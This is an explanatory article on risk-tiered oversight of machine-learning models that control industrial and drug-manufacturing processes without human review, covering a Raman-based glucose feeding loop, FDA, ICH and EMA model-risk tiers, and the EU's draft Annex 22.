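# Risk-tiered oversight of AI that controls industrial processes without human review

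## How an AI system comes to control a process without human review

Automatic controls make most of the minute-to-minute adjustments in chemical works, power stations and drug plants. Instruments measure a temperature, pressure or concentration, and a computer opens a valve or speeds up a pump in response. This equipment is called operational technology, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. In some plants the computer now relies on a machine-learning model, and no person checks each change before it takes effect. Under risk-tiered oversight, regulators, standards bodies and plant owners sort such systems into tiers and ask for more proof, tighter limits or closer supervision in the higher ones.

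### A loop that feeds cells

Many protein drugs come from hamster ovary cells grown in a stirred tank called a bioreactor. The cells live on glucose and begin to die if it runs out. Large swings in the glucose level can also change the yield and composition of the product. *Halfway to Automated Feeding of Chinese Hamster Ovary Cells* (Tomažič and Škrjanc, 2023) analysed 10-litre cultures in which staff measured the glucose once a day with a laboratory instrument and fed the cells by hand.

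*Advanced glucose control strategies leveraging Raman spectroscopy* (Banner, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop that controls glucose in a culture. In a closed loop, a system measures a process, works out a change, makes it, then measures the result and repeats. Here, a probe shines a laser into the culture and records how the molecules scatter the light (Raman spectroscopy), producing one spectrum every 12.5 minutes. A small computer estimates the glucose concentration from each spectrum, using a statistical model that the team had fitted to 85 laboratory measurements from four earlier cultures. The control system compares the estimate with the target value, or setpoint, which in one vessel was 4 grams per litre until day 5 and 6 grams per litre after that. If glucose is too low, a pump adds enough to make up the difference. The next spectrum shows the effect of the dose and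 so provides the feedback for the next adjustment.

To allow for error, the computer calculates a 99% prediction interval around each estimate ŷ, given by ŷ ± t√(MSE × (1 + h)). MSE is the model's mean squared error on its training data, t is a constant that depends on the confidence level and the amount of data, and h measures how far the new spectrum lies from those in the training set. The pump runs only if the top of the interval is below the setpoint. With the published training error, the margin is roughly 1 gram per litre, so at a setpoint of 6, an estimate of 5.5 leaves the pump off, while an estimate of 4.8 triggers a dose of 1.2 grams per litre. The team chose the upper bound to guard against overfeeding. However, an unfamiliar spectrum has a large h, which widens the interval and makes the loop slower to feed, the wrong response if the cells are starving.

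Under automatic control, the pump ran 38 times in one vessel and 39 in the other over fourteen days, compared with 13 times under manual control with two samples a day. From day 6 on, the standard deviation of glucose in the vessel with the higher setpoint was 0.46 grams per litre, compared with 2.03 under manual feeding. In the manual culture with the lower setpoint, glucose ran out several times. Banner and colleagues also report up to 35% more product, but they ran only one automated vessel per feeding strategy, so the evidence for steadier glucose is much stronger. Between days 10 and 12, the small computer overheated and both vessels lost automatic feeding until the team fitted heat sinks and fans.

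### Four roles for a model

The same glucose model could serve a plant in four ways, and they differ in who makes the change.

| Role of the model | In the bioreactor | Does a person review each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Informs an operator | A screen displays the estimated glucose level | Yes: the operator decides whether and how much to feed |
| Recommends an action | The screen proposes a dose | Yes: the operator accepts or rejects it |
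| Adjusts setpoints | The model raises the target from 4 to 6 grams per litre, and a simpler controller works the pump | No |
| Drives the equipment | The model's output starts the pump | No |

People stop reviewing each action once the model begins to adjust setpoints. The loop that Banner and colleagues built belongs in the last row, even though its learned part only estimates a concentration and a fixed rule controls the pump. No one checks the estimate before the pump acts on it, so a wrong estimate gives the cells the wrong dose. Drug makers have been moving toward this kind of control for some time. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023), a discussion paper from the US drug regulator, describes control systems that adapt process parameters to real-time data and notes that several manufacturers had already reported combining AI with process knowledge in this way.

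A system that only recommends actions can still control a process in practice. If an operator accepts every dose the system proposes, the operator delays each dose but doesn't check it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, its owner should presume that the system is automated and supervise it accordingly. The EDPS was considering welfare claims and police decisions, but its reasoning also applies fairly well to control rooms.

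### The layers of a plant

A plant's controls are arranged in layers, and each basic controller in the lowest layer holds a single quantity at its setpoint. Most of these controllers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a method that long predates machine learning. A PID controller computes its output from three terms: the current gap between setpoint and measurement, the gap accumulated over time, and the rate at which the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the weight of each term.

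Supervisory control sits above the basic controllers, adjusting their setpoints and leaving the valves to them. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, names written rules and model predictive control as two traditional forms of it. In model predictive control, a computer uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effect of possible moves, makes the best one, and forecasts again at the next step.

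Operators monitor both layers through screens and alarms. An alarm draws attention to a departure from normal limits that needs a timely response. The last layer is a separate safety system. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes normal operating limits, within which the process controls work, from the wider safe operating limits, which the protection system keeps the process from exceeding. If the process is heading outside the safe limits, a trip shuts it down or otherwise brings it to a safe state. An interlock blocks a dangerous command, whether it came from an operator or a controller. In the glucose example, an interlock might cap the volume the pump can deliver in an hour, whatever the model's estimate. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the process controls that one fault does not disable both.

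Learned models can be used at several of these levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, lists typical uses by layer. Most are advisory, such as spotting equipment faults, predicting maintenance and supporting operators' decisions. But some modern devices at the local controller level already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) collects research that goes further, with learned controllers at both the basic layer and the setpoint layer above it.

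### Where the person stands

Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, defined three terms for the human role in its 2020 model framework for AI governance. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. With a human on the loop, which the framework also calls "over the loop", the system acts alone while a person watches and can take over. With the human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it. The meaning of "on the loop" varies somewhat. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces an EU expert group's definition, which also includes human intervention during the system's design, whereas *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term only for a supervisor who steps in when necessary.

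Control without review of each action therefore covers two of the three arrangements, and a plant can move between them without anyone changing the software. A feeding loop has a human on the loop while a technician watches the screen, but it effectively has none at three in the morning, when the laboratory is empty and no alarm would summon anyone.

Having a person approve every decision is impractical mainly because there are so many. With one spectrum every 12.5 minutes for fourteen days, the controller decides about 1,600 times whether to feed the cells. A rota of technicians could approve the 39 doses, though some approvals would be needed at night. Approving the other 1,560 or so decisions, which leave the pump off, would be much harder, and a missed dose can hurt the cells as much as a wrong one. Even so, this process is slow compared with one in which a controller corrects a flow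 every five seconds, making 17,280 changes a day.

Waiting for approval also makes control worse, because the process keeps changing in the meantime. In the Banner study's manual cultures, for example, staff had to raise glucose to 2 grams per litre above the level that triggered a dose to cover the hours between samples, which made glucose levels swing. The EU expert group concluded that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and PDPC cites high-speed financial trading as a case where it would be unfeasible.

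Speed is also a risk. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They propose thresholds at which the system must stop and bring in a person. In a fast control loop, a person can realistically approve only the range of permitted actions, the conditions for a handover and any change to the model.

### What changes when the controller is learned

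Industrial controllers acted without human review before they used AI. Even the "manual" cultures in the Banner study had automatic loops that held the temperature at 35.5 °C, the acidity at pH 7.0 and the dissolved oxygen at half saturation, without anyone approving each addition of gas. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) cites a 1978 paper on industrial applications of model predictive control, and HSE has had guidance on programmable electronics in safety-related systems since 1987. Closed glucose loops are not new either. *Raman spectroscopy as a process analytical technology for pharmaceutical manufacturing and bioprocessing* describes one in which Craven and colleagues took a spectrum every six minutes and held a 15-litre culture at 11 millimoles (about 2 grams) of glucose per litre. The absence of review is therefore a poor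 reason for alarm on its own. Engineers accepted it because they knew a good deal about how their controllers would behave.

Engineers know less about a learned controller than about a conventional one. A person wrote the conventional controller's rule, and an engineer can calculate a PID controller's response to any error from its three weights. A learned controller gets its rule from data. In reinforcement learning, the family of methods that Bloor and colleagues survey, an algorithm tries out actions, often in a simulation, and gradually shapes a policy, which is a function that takes the state of the process and returns an action. The algorithm seeks the policy with the lowest expected total cost, where cost might mean distance from the setpoint plus energy used. Limits can be expressed as probabilities, such as a requirement that the temperature stay in its permitted range with probability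 at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. A common formulation requires only that limits be met on average, which Bloor and colleagues judge typically insufficient for engineering. A reactor can respect its temperature limit on average and still overheat in a particular batch. The standard methods also do not guarantee stability, the property that the process settles down instead of oscillating ever more widely.

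A model's performance is hard to predict under conditions outside its training data. If it is trained in simulation, any mismatch between the simulated plant and the real one is a source of error. A model trained on real measurements covers only the conditions someone happened to record, so Banner and colleagues kept a badly grown culture in their training set. On a fifth culture, held back from training, the typical glucose error rose from 0.38 to 0.49 grams per litre, but the model was still about as accurate as a standard laboratory analyser. That culture came from the same cell line and grew in the same kind of vessel, so the test is little evidence of how the model would perform with another cell line or at production scale.

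A model that starts out accurate may not stay accurate. CISA and its partners use the term drift for the loss of accuracy that occurs when a model receives data unlike its training data, for example after a change to the production process. The glucose loop is open to drift because the nutrient feeds make the culture fluoresce, which partly hides the Raman signal. If a supplier altered the feed's recipe, the spectrum could shift with no change in the glucose, and the pump would act on a reading that was too high or too low. Retraining on fresh data can correct drift, but it also replaces the model that the plant tested. FDA raises this difficulty about adaptive models, which keep learning while in use. Drug plants validate a model and then update it through formal change control, and a model that changes continuously does not fit that procedure. A static model, which stays fixed after release,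 fits the procedure well but is more exposed to drift.

Some designers try to combine the benefits of learning with the predictability of older controls. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a learning algorithm search for good operating parameters in a simulated plant, then used them in an ordinary PID controller. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) similarly describes a learned policy that tunes an expert-written operating recipe and its PID controllers within a range that experts have certified. An engineer can read the resulting settings, but can seldom read a policy that controls the valves directly.

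### The question that tiers answer

A glucose pump on a laboratory bench and a pressure controller on a chemical reactor can both run on learned models with nobody approving their actions, but it would be odd to hold them to the same requirements. Someone has to decide what proof each system needs before it starts, what limits apply while it runs, and how it is supervised. Four approaches are in use. The first grades a model by how much its output counts in a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The second keeps a person in every critical decision and leaves the routine ones to the machine. The third, which lawmakers tend to use, bases duties on a system's legal category and level of autonomy. The fourth comes from safety engineers, who would let the AI act alone within limits that independent equipment enforces. They grade that equipment by safety integrity level, a scale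 from 1 to 4 for how reliably it must work.

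## Grading AI by its influence on a decision and the consequence of error

Drug regulators grade a model by what people use it for. One reason to do so is that proving a model works takes test batches, laboratory measurements and specialists' time, and a manufacturer that uses them on a harmless model has less left for a dangerous one. Heavy demands can also lower quality, since many models make drugs more uniform. *An examination of process models and model risk frameworks for pharmaceutical manufacturing* (O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such models, including software in a commercial plant that estimated the moisture in a dryer and adjusted the air accordingly. Drying took 20% less time, and tablet weight varied half as much. If regulators demanded the fullest proof for every model, some manufacturers would probably do without such controllers and make less consistent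 tablets.

Grading by use also keeps the tiers independent of technique. A simple regression and a neural network that do the same job belong in the same tier, so regulators do not have to rewrite the tiers whenever a new kind of model appears. The neural network may still require more evidence to meet that tier's standard.

### ICH's three classes of impact

ICH, the international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, ranks models by impact, meaning how much they contribute to assuring product quality. It ties the amount of oversight to this rank. Its *Points to Consider (R2)* (2011) sets this out in a section on models, which the US regulator, the FDA, reissued in *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers* (2012).

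Low-impact models help scientists develop a product or process, for example by finding a better formulation. Medium-impact models help assure quality alongside other measurements. ICH puts many of the checks that plants run during production in this class. A model has high impact if its prediction is itself a significant indicator of quality, for example when it estimates a tablet's drug content or replaces a laboratory test of how the tablet dissolves.

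The same software can change class when the plant uses it differently. In ICH's example, a statistical model that monitors a process for unusual variation has medium impact while the plant also tests the finished product in the traditional way, and high impact if the plant uses the model to help replace those tests. Models that control a process usually have medium or high impact. ICH suggests medium impact, for example, for a feed-forward controller that measures the incoming material and adjusts the tablet press in advance.

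The ICH scheme leaves out how much harm an error would do. O’Connor and colleagues call it one-dimensional because it classes a model only by its influence over quality decisions. They compare two models that use near-infrared light to check how evenly a drug is mixed into powder. Both serve as in-process controls and have the same influence, so they fall into the same ICH class. But one checks a high-dose product and the other a low-dose product, in which uneven mixing is much more dangerous. If a stray grain adds half a milligram of drug to a tablet, a 500-milligram dose rises by 0.1%, while a 1-milligram dose rises by 50%. O’Connor and colleagues suggest rating the high-dose model low risk and the low-dose model medium risk.

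### The second axis

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers physics-based computer models of medical devices. As O'Connor and colleagues describe it, an assessor starts with a question of interest and a context of use, which states what the model does and what other data people will use with it. The assessor then rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, and combines the two ratings into model risk. This risk determines how much verification and validation the model needs. Verification checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares predictions with measurements to test how well the model represents the real process.

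Part of the standard fits machine-learning models poorly. An engineer can examine the equations of a physics-based model and question each assumption. A machine-learning model's assumptions lie in its training data instead of in equations someone wrote, so O'Connor and colleagues propose that the assessor check whether the data represent the conditions of use.

ICH has also taken up the second axis, in its M15 guideline on models in drug development. Marshall's *Model qualification and relief from regulatory review* summarises a draft in a table with separate rows for influence and for the consequence of a wrong decision. The table also has a row for "impact", which refers to whether the use is already a regulatory standard, so "high-impact" means something different in M15 than in the 2011 scheme.

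### FDA's seven steps

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, applies the opening steps of ASME V&V 40 to AI. It covers AI whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA counts a manufacturer's own steps to comply with its production rules among those decisions, so AI on a production line can fall within the scope. The guidance excludes drug discovery and office tools that don't affect patients or product quality. It is not binding even when final, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way.

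In June 2026, seventeen months after publication, FDA still listed the document as a draft and marked it "Not for implementation". The agency's drug centre has AI on its list of planned guidance, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, though this could be a separate document. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have made the pace of the agency's AI policy uncertain. A final version may not contain the term "AI", since FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead under an executive order.

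Under the draft, a manufacturer works through seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other information they will use with it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
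5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

FDA defines credibility as trust, supported by evidence, in a model's performance in a particular context of use. Showing that a model is credible for one job therefore doesn't show that it is credible for another, even in the same plant.

The third step sets the tier based on model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes to answering the question, relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is the "significance of an adverse outcome resulting from an incorrect decision" on that question. FDA wants manufacturers to consider both the severity and probability of that outcome, and to rate consequence without regard to how the model is used, so that the two ratings stay independent. FDA defines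 model risk as the chance that an output leads to a harmful wrong decision and excludes any risk intrinsic to the model, so a reliable model and an unreliable one in the same job start with the same risk rating.

FDA combines the model's influence on a decision and the consequence of error in a matrix, where model risk rises from low to high as either rating increases. It gives no formula and leaves the ratings to expert judgement. FDA strongly encourages manufacturers to discuss the ratings with the agency early, which matters because the manufacturer writes the context of use and has an interest in a low rating.

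### A vial and a patient

FDA works through the first three steps for two hypothetical products. One of them, Drug B, is an injectable medicine in multi-dose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to detect wrong fill levels from images of every vial, so the question of interest is whether the vials meet the specification for fill volume. Volume is a critical quality attribute, a property that must stay within limits for the drug to be safe and effective. If a vial holds too little, a nurse may be unable to withdraw the labelled amount or may combine several vials to make up one dose. Either can lead to a medication error, so FDA rates the decision consequence high.

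Before releasing each batch, the manufacturer also measures the fill volume independently in a representative sample of vials. Because the AI system is not the only check on volume, FDA rates the model's influence low and its risk medium.

Low is the lowest rating for influence, so if R(low, high) is medium, as in the example, every use with a high consequence is rated at least medium. Independent measurement and other tests at the plant can move such a model out of the top tier, but not below medium.

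FDA does not specify a sample size for Drug B, and a sample catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the plant measures 50 vials per batch and a fraction p of all vials is underfilled. The sample contains at least one underfilled vial with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. If a worn nozzle underfills 10% of the vials, that probability is 99.5%. If only 1% are underfilled, it is about 40%, and the camera is the only check that examines every vial. A rating of low influence is fair for common faults but seems too low for rare ones. In FDA's favour, a plant that adds the camera to its existing tests is no worse off than before when the camera misses a vial. The rating becomes harder to defend if the plant later relaxes other checks because the camera seems to work.

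The clinical example has no second check. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours under observation in a clinic after taking it. The sponsor now proposes using a model to estimate each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and sending those with a low estimate home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of error are high. The model's estimate alone determines who stays, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment nearby.

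FDA's seventh step lists five options for when the evidence is too weak for a model's tier. For the vials, a manufacturer could add another source of evidence, such as weighing each vial, which would lower the camera's influence. It could test the model more rigorously or train it on more images. It could also add a control, such as rejecting every vial for which the model's confidence is low, or try a different modelling approach. If none of these worked, it would have to revise or abandon the proposed use. The option to add evidence is one of the best arguments for the two-axis scheme, because it rewards a plant for installing independent measurements that would catch the model's mistakes.

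### Four hypothetical cases from manufacturing

O'Connor and colleagues applied the ASME scheme to four hypothetical cases based on published uses of models. They work for the FDA and for European, French and Dutch regulators, but write in a personal capacity.

| Use of the model | Rated by | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera checks vial volume, with sample testing | FDA | Low | High | Medium |
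| Model alone decides who needs inpatient monitoring | FDA | High | High | High |
| Near-infrared model measures drug content for tablet release | O’Connor and colleagues | High | High | High |
| Residence-time model identifies material to divert | O’Connor and colleagues | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Machine learning forecasts product concentration in a bioreactor | O’Connor and colleagues | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
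| Machine learning looks for quality attributes of cell therapies | O’Connor and colleagues | Low | Low to medium | Low |

In the near-infrared case, an instrument beside the production line shines light on tablets, and a statistical model converts the spectrum into an estimate of drug content. The plant relies on that estimate to release the product without the usual laboratory test and to divert tablets that fail. Influence and consequence of error are both rated high because a wrong estimate could send tablets of the wrong strength to patients.

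The residence-time model is used for a continuous line, where powder enters at one end and tablets leave at the other. Material mixes on the way, so a brief fault at a feeder emerges later as a longer, shallower disturbance. If E(θ) is the distribution of the time θ that material spends in the line, the drug concentration leaving at time t is a weighted average of earlier inputs: c_out(t) = ∫ E(θ) c_in(t − θ) dθ. The model calculates c_in from the feeders' weight loss, then predicts when substandard material will arrive and when it will have passed, so the line can divert it. A near-infrared sensor just before the tablet press separately measures the concentration.

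In the bioreactor case, an algorithm chooses among five machine-learning models to predict the next day's product concentration. Operators can then act before a batch goes wrong, and later laboratory measurements show whether the forecast was right. This is not a closed loop, because a person decides how to respond to the forecast. In the cell-therapy case, machine learning searches detailed measurements of cells for properties that predict how patients fare. Manufacturers may use the results to decide what to test in future, but the system does not control production or release batches.

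These ratings are less consistent with FDA's later draft than they look. O'Connor and colleagues use the near-infrared sensor in the residence-time case to justify rating both influence and consequence as medium. In FDA's vial example, the sample test lowers only influence, and consequence stays high. Similarly, ICH said in 2011 that how critical a quality attribute is depends mainly on the severity of harm, and that adding controls does not change it. Tablet strength matters to a patient at least as much as vial volume, so under FDA's definitions the residence-time model's consequence would probably be high, and its overall risk might exceed medium.

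The low consequence in the bioreactor case is easier to defend. FDA's definition of consequence includes the probability of harm, and a mistaken forecast would have to get past several later controls before it affected a patient. But it can be hard to tell whether a safeguard lowers influence, by supplying other evidence on the question, or lowers consequence, by making harm from a wrong answer less likely. Two careful assessors could disagree about that and put the same model in different tiers. The distinction is even harder to draw in a closed loop, where the model's output is itself the action and each action changes the next measurement.

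### The European version

The European Medicines Agency's *Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models* (2024), published for comment, sorts process models into three tiers using the same two factors, influence on a decision and the consequence of error. It does not focus on AI, though the agency (EMA) expects that its principles may apply there too. EMA also considers how critical the manufacturing step is, whether production is continuous or in batches, and how dangerous the medicine is, including its therapeutic index, the margin between an effective dose and a harmful one. An applicant assesses each model alone and then together with the plant's other models and controls, which can reveal where one model depends on another.

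In EMA's examples, a residence-time model is high risk without any related measurement but medium risk with a near-infrared sensor alongside it, which is also the rating O'Connor and colleagues gave. A model that supports release without the full set of laboratory tests is also high risk. A digital twin in shadow mode (a simulation that runs beside the process without affecting it) is low risk.

Unlike FDA, EMA includes the model's performance among the factors that determine risk. This seems a mistake, because the proof is supposed to establish performance, and an applicant could cite promising early results as a reason to do less testing.

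EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, objects in its *Submission of comments on 'Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models'* that EMA illustrates the three levels without defining them. It also points out that ICH spoke of impact where EMA speaks of risk, and asks whether a model with high impact could pose only a medium or low risk to quality. It could if influence and consequence were graded separately, and FDA's matrix would permit this for a model with high influence over a minor decision. EFPIA also argues that a model is inherently low risk, however sophisticated it is, if the plant tests the finished product for the relevant attribute. FDA's vial example contradicts this, and FDA has the better argument where the final test covers only a sample.

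EFPIA's complaint about paperwork is stronger. EMA would require manufacturers to file detailed maintenance plans even for medium-risk models, and changing a filed procedure later can require another application. EFPIA wants to keep these plans at the plant, where inspectors can read them, and says similar burdens have already slowed the adoption of near-infrared methods. It offers no figures, and it represents the companies that would bear the cost. Still, FDA's draft partly meets EFPIA's request by keeping the detailed plan in the site's quality system and including a summary in the application.

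### What a higher tier demands

ICH and EMA set out their documentation requirements by tier.

| Tier | ICH's classes, as FDA published them | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An account of how the model informed decisions during development | A general description of the model and its use, with no validation data for the model |
| Medium | Assumptions, inputs, outputs and relevant equations, a comparison of predictions with measurements, and the other controls that limit the effect of errors | A detailed description, the reasons for choosing the model and its data, a summary of validation, and a maintenance protocol |
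| High | In addition: sample sizes, treatment of the data, choice of variables, reasons for the acceptance criteria, internal and external validation, and an approach to later verification | In addition: a full validation report with training, validation and test data, and the range of conditions in which the model works |

FDA has one list of information for all models, and how much it requests depends on the model's risk. The list covers the model's inputs, outputs and structure, the source and labelling of its data, the training method, and performance figures with confidence intervals. FDA may request minimal information for some low-risk models, and everything on the list plus further information for high-risk models.

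Acceptance criteria also become stricter as risk rises. For the vial camera, one criterion might cap the share of underfilled vials that the model misses. However, FDA, EMA and ICH don't set a number. The manufacturer proposes and justifies a limit, so two plants with the same camera could work to different limits unless the regulator notices and objects. That flexibility is hard to avoid in guidance that covers everything from tablets to cell therapies, but it means that a tier sets how thorough the manufacturer's argument must be without setting how accurate the model must be.

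Test data should be independent of the data developers used to train the model and choose among its versions. In a factory, the test data can come from different batches. For a high-risk model, EMA asks how many independent batches the manufacturer used, how many samples came from each, and whether they reflect the variation of routine production. By that standard, the single held-back culture in the Banner study would be weak evidence for a high-risk use in production.

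For high-risk models, EMA also asks applicants to address conditions that ordinary batches may never produce. They should quantify the uncertainty of predictions, justify the disturbances they used to test the model, and, where relevant, examine the point at which it fails. If they developed the model in a laboratory or pilot plant, they also need to show that it works at commercial scale. ICH suggests running a model in parallel with the reference method when a plant first introduces it and repeating the comparison as needed. EMA does not generally expect applicants to submit algorithms, and it lets them keep the records of their code checks at the plant.

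### Monitoring and re-testing after a change

FDA singles out manufacturing as a place where life cycle maintenance, the planned work of keeping a model fit for its context of use, is important. A model on a production line runs for years while materials and equipment change, whereas many analyses that companies send to FDA use a fixed set of data once. A maintenance plan specifies the performance measures, how often staff check them, and what triggers a new test, with more oversight for riskier models.

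One such check measures how far new inputs lie from the training data. O'Connor and colleagues mention Hotelling's T-squared, which for a set of readings x is T² = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄), where x̄ and S are the mean and covariance matrix of the training data. A high value indicates that the model is working in unfamiliar conditions, even before anyone knows whether its prediction is wrong. Staff can also test a model by deliberately changing the process. For the residence-time model, O'Connor and colleagues suggest lowering the drug concentration in one step and comparing the model's prediction with laboratory measurements.

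When the model or the process changes, FDA expects the manufacturer to assess the effect through its change-management system. If the effect is large, the manufacturer may need to retrain the model and repeat part of the credibility plan. If the change affects the model's performance, the manufacturer should report the change to FDA under the usual rules for changes after approval.

O'Connor and colleagues grade changes to a model by their effect on its performance and on product quality. A minor change might be adjusting one fitted parameter of the residence-time model because a new supplier's powder flows differently. A moderate change might be giving that model a new structure to match new equipment. A major change might be altering the validation acceptance criteria for the near-infrared tablet model, since the plant uses that model to release the product.

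They treat retraining the bioreactor model on additional production runs as a minor change, but loosening its permitted error as a moderate one. They reason that a plant can commit to a level of accuracy instead of a fixed set of parameters. Adaptive models could then be approved, since their permitted error can stay fixed while their parameters change. The weakness of this approach is that routine batches mostly test routine conditions, so a retrained model could meet its accuracy limit every week and still respond worse than its predecessor to a rare fault.

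Regulators can also agree to some changes in advance. EMA wants the maintenance protocol for medium- and high-risk models to separate the updates a manufacturer may make alone from those that need approval. It allows for frequent updates, such as every ten operating hours. FDA similarly lets manufacturers propose, in the original application, which later changes they could make without a new submission. Standard frameworks for updating and requalifying models that combine physical equations with machine learning are still emerging, according to *Bridging data and theory*, a paper on modelling drug crystallisation. It describes regulatory acceptance beyond established measurement techniques as largely case by case.

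### When a person must review an output

FDA's draft, EMA's considerations and ICH's section on models contain no rule on when a human must review a model's output, even for the highest tier. A manufacturer with a high-risk model needs more evidence, but it can in principle supply that evidence without having a person review the model's output before it affects the process. The EU's separate draft on AI in drug manufacturing addresses the human role more directly.

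FDA mentions a "human in the loop" only in its advice on testing. If the context of use includes such a person, the manufacturer should evaluate the performance of the model alone and of the person and model together. Under FDA's definition, a model's influence falls only when other evidence contributes to the answer, so an inspector who passes every vial that the camera passes shouldn't lower the model's tier.

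People remain responsible for the finished product. FDA notes that a manufacturer's quality control unit is ultimately responsible for the drug's quality, and ICH describes a formal decision to release or reject each batch. In a cell culture with automatic feeding, that decision comes after the controller has made every feeding choice.

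## Keeping a person in critical decisions

Under FDA's draft, a manufacturer can in principle justify any level of model risk with enough evidence. Under the second approach, above some level of criticality, a person must make the decision or certain kinds of model are excluded, however well they perform in tests. A European draft on AI in drug manufacturing takes this approach. Cybersecurity agencies give similar but less strict advice to operators of power stations, waterworks and other infrastructure.

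### The case for a fixed line

Tests are weak evidence about rare errors. Suppose a plant can tolerate one dangerous error in 10,000 batches. If a model makes no such error in n independent test batches, the highest error rate p still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. The plant would therefore need some 30,000 test batches without a dangerous error, which would take 300 years at 100 batches a year. Engineers can simulate batches instead, but a simulation leaves out the faults that nobody thought of. For the worst errors, a regulator can therefore reasonably decide that good test results aren't enough to justify removing human review.

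Test results also apply only to the system that produced them. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) describes validation as a claim of continuity, in which earlier evidence still counts only if the current system is sufficiently connected to the one the plant tested. A model that modifies itself during use breaks that connection, and a higher test score doesn't restore it.

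A fixed line is also easier to enforce, because whether a model's parameters are frozen is a question of fact. Under a graded scheme, the manufacturer rates its own model and gains from a low rating, and an inspector who disagrees has to argue about influence and consequence.

People who still make decisions also stay in practice. CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

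None of this shows that a person decides better than a model. No plant has tested its operators on 30,000 batches either. A human check helps only if the person catches errors that the model makes, and whether they do has to be tested. The argument for excluding certain kinds of model is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how well people perform.

### What the European draft excludes

*Annex 22* is a proposed addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. EMA's inspectors drafted it with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for drug inspectorates in and beyond Europe, and the consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. It would also affect manufacturers outside the EU, since Drapeau notes that they have to follow EU GMP if they export there.

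The draft covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those with a "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". Of these, it accepts only static models with deterministic outputs, so the same input always gives the same output.

| Kind of model | Critical use | Non-critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic | Yes, after the draft's tests | Outside the draft's scope |
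| Adaptive (the draft's word is "dynamic") | No | Outside the draft's scope |
| Probabilistic, so the same input may give different outputs | No | Outside the draft's scope |
| Generative AI, including large language models | No | Yes, if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that outputs are suitable |

The glucose model in the Banner study would meet both requirements. Its parameters stay fixed, and the same spectrum always gives the same estimate and prediction interval. Some reinforcement learning policies choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, which the draft excludes, but an engineer can often make such a policy deterministic by having it always take the most likely action.

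Determinism has limited value. It makes tests repeatable, which helps an inspector, but real sensors rarely produce the same readings twice, and a deterministic model can respond very differently to two almost identical spectra. Drapeau also points out that drug makers already validate naturally variable processes, such as potency tests on living cells, by setting limits on the variation. The case for requiring a model to stay static is stronger, because otherwise plant staff cannot tell which model they tested.

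### Testing, confidence and explanation

Before testing begins, an expert in the process has to approve a description of the model's task and its expected inputs, including rare ones. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria. FDA lets manufacturers justify their own level of accuracy, but the European draft requires the model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 92% of cracked vials, a camera that replaces them has to catch at least 92%. Drapeau doubts that many companies could apply this clause, because most have never measured their staff's error rate.

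The draft also requires enough test data, in total and in each subgroup, to give adequate statistical confidence. This is hard to meet for rare defects. If the camera finds 28 of the 30 cracked vials in a test set, its measured detection rate is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 98%, so the plant could not yet show that the camera matches its inspectors.

Developers must not have seen the test data. If the plant takes test data from a larger pool, it must set that data aside before training starts, restrict access to it and log every use. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If a small company can't arrange that, they should work in a pair with a colleague who has not seen the data.

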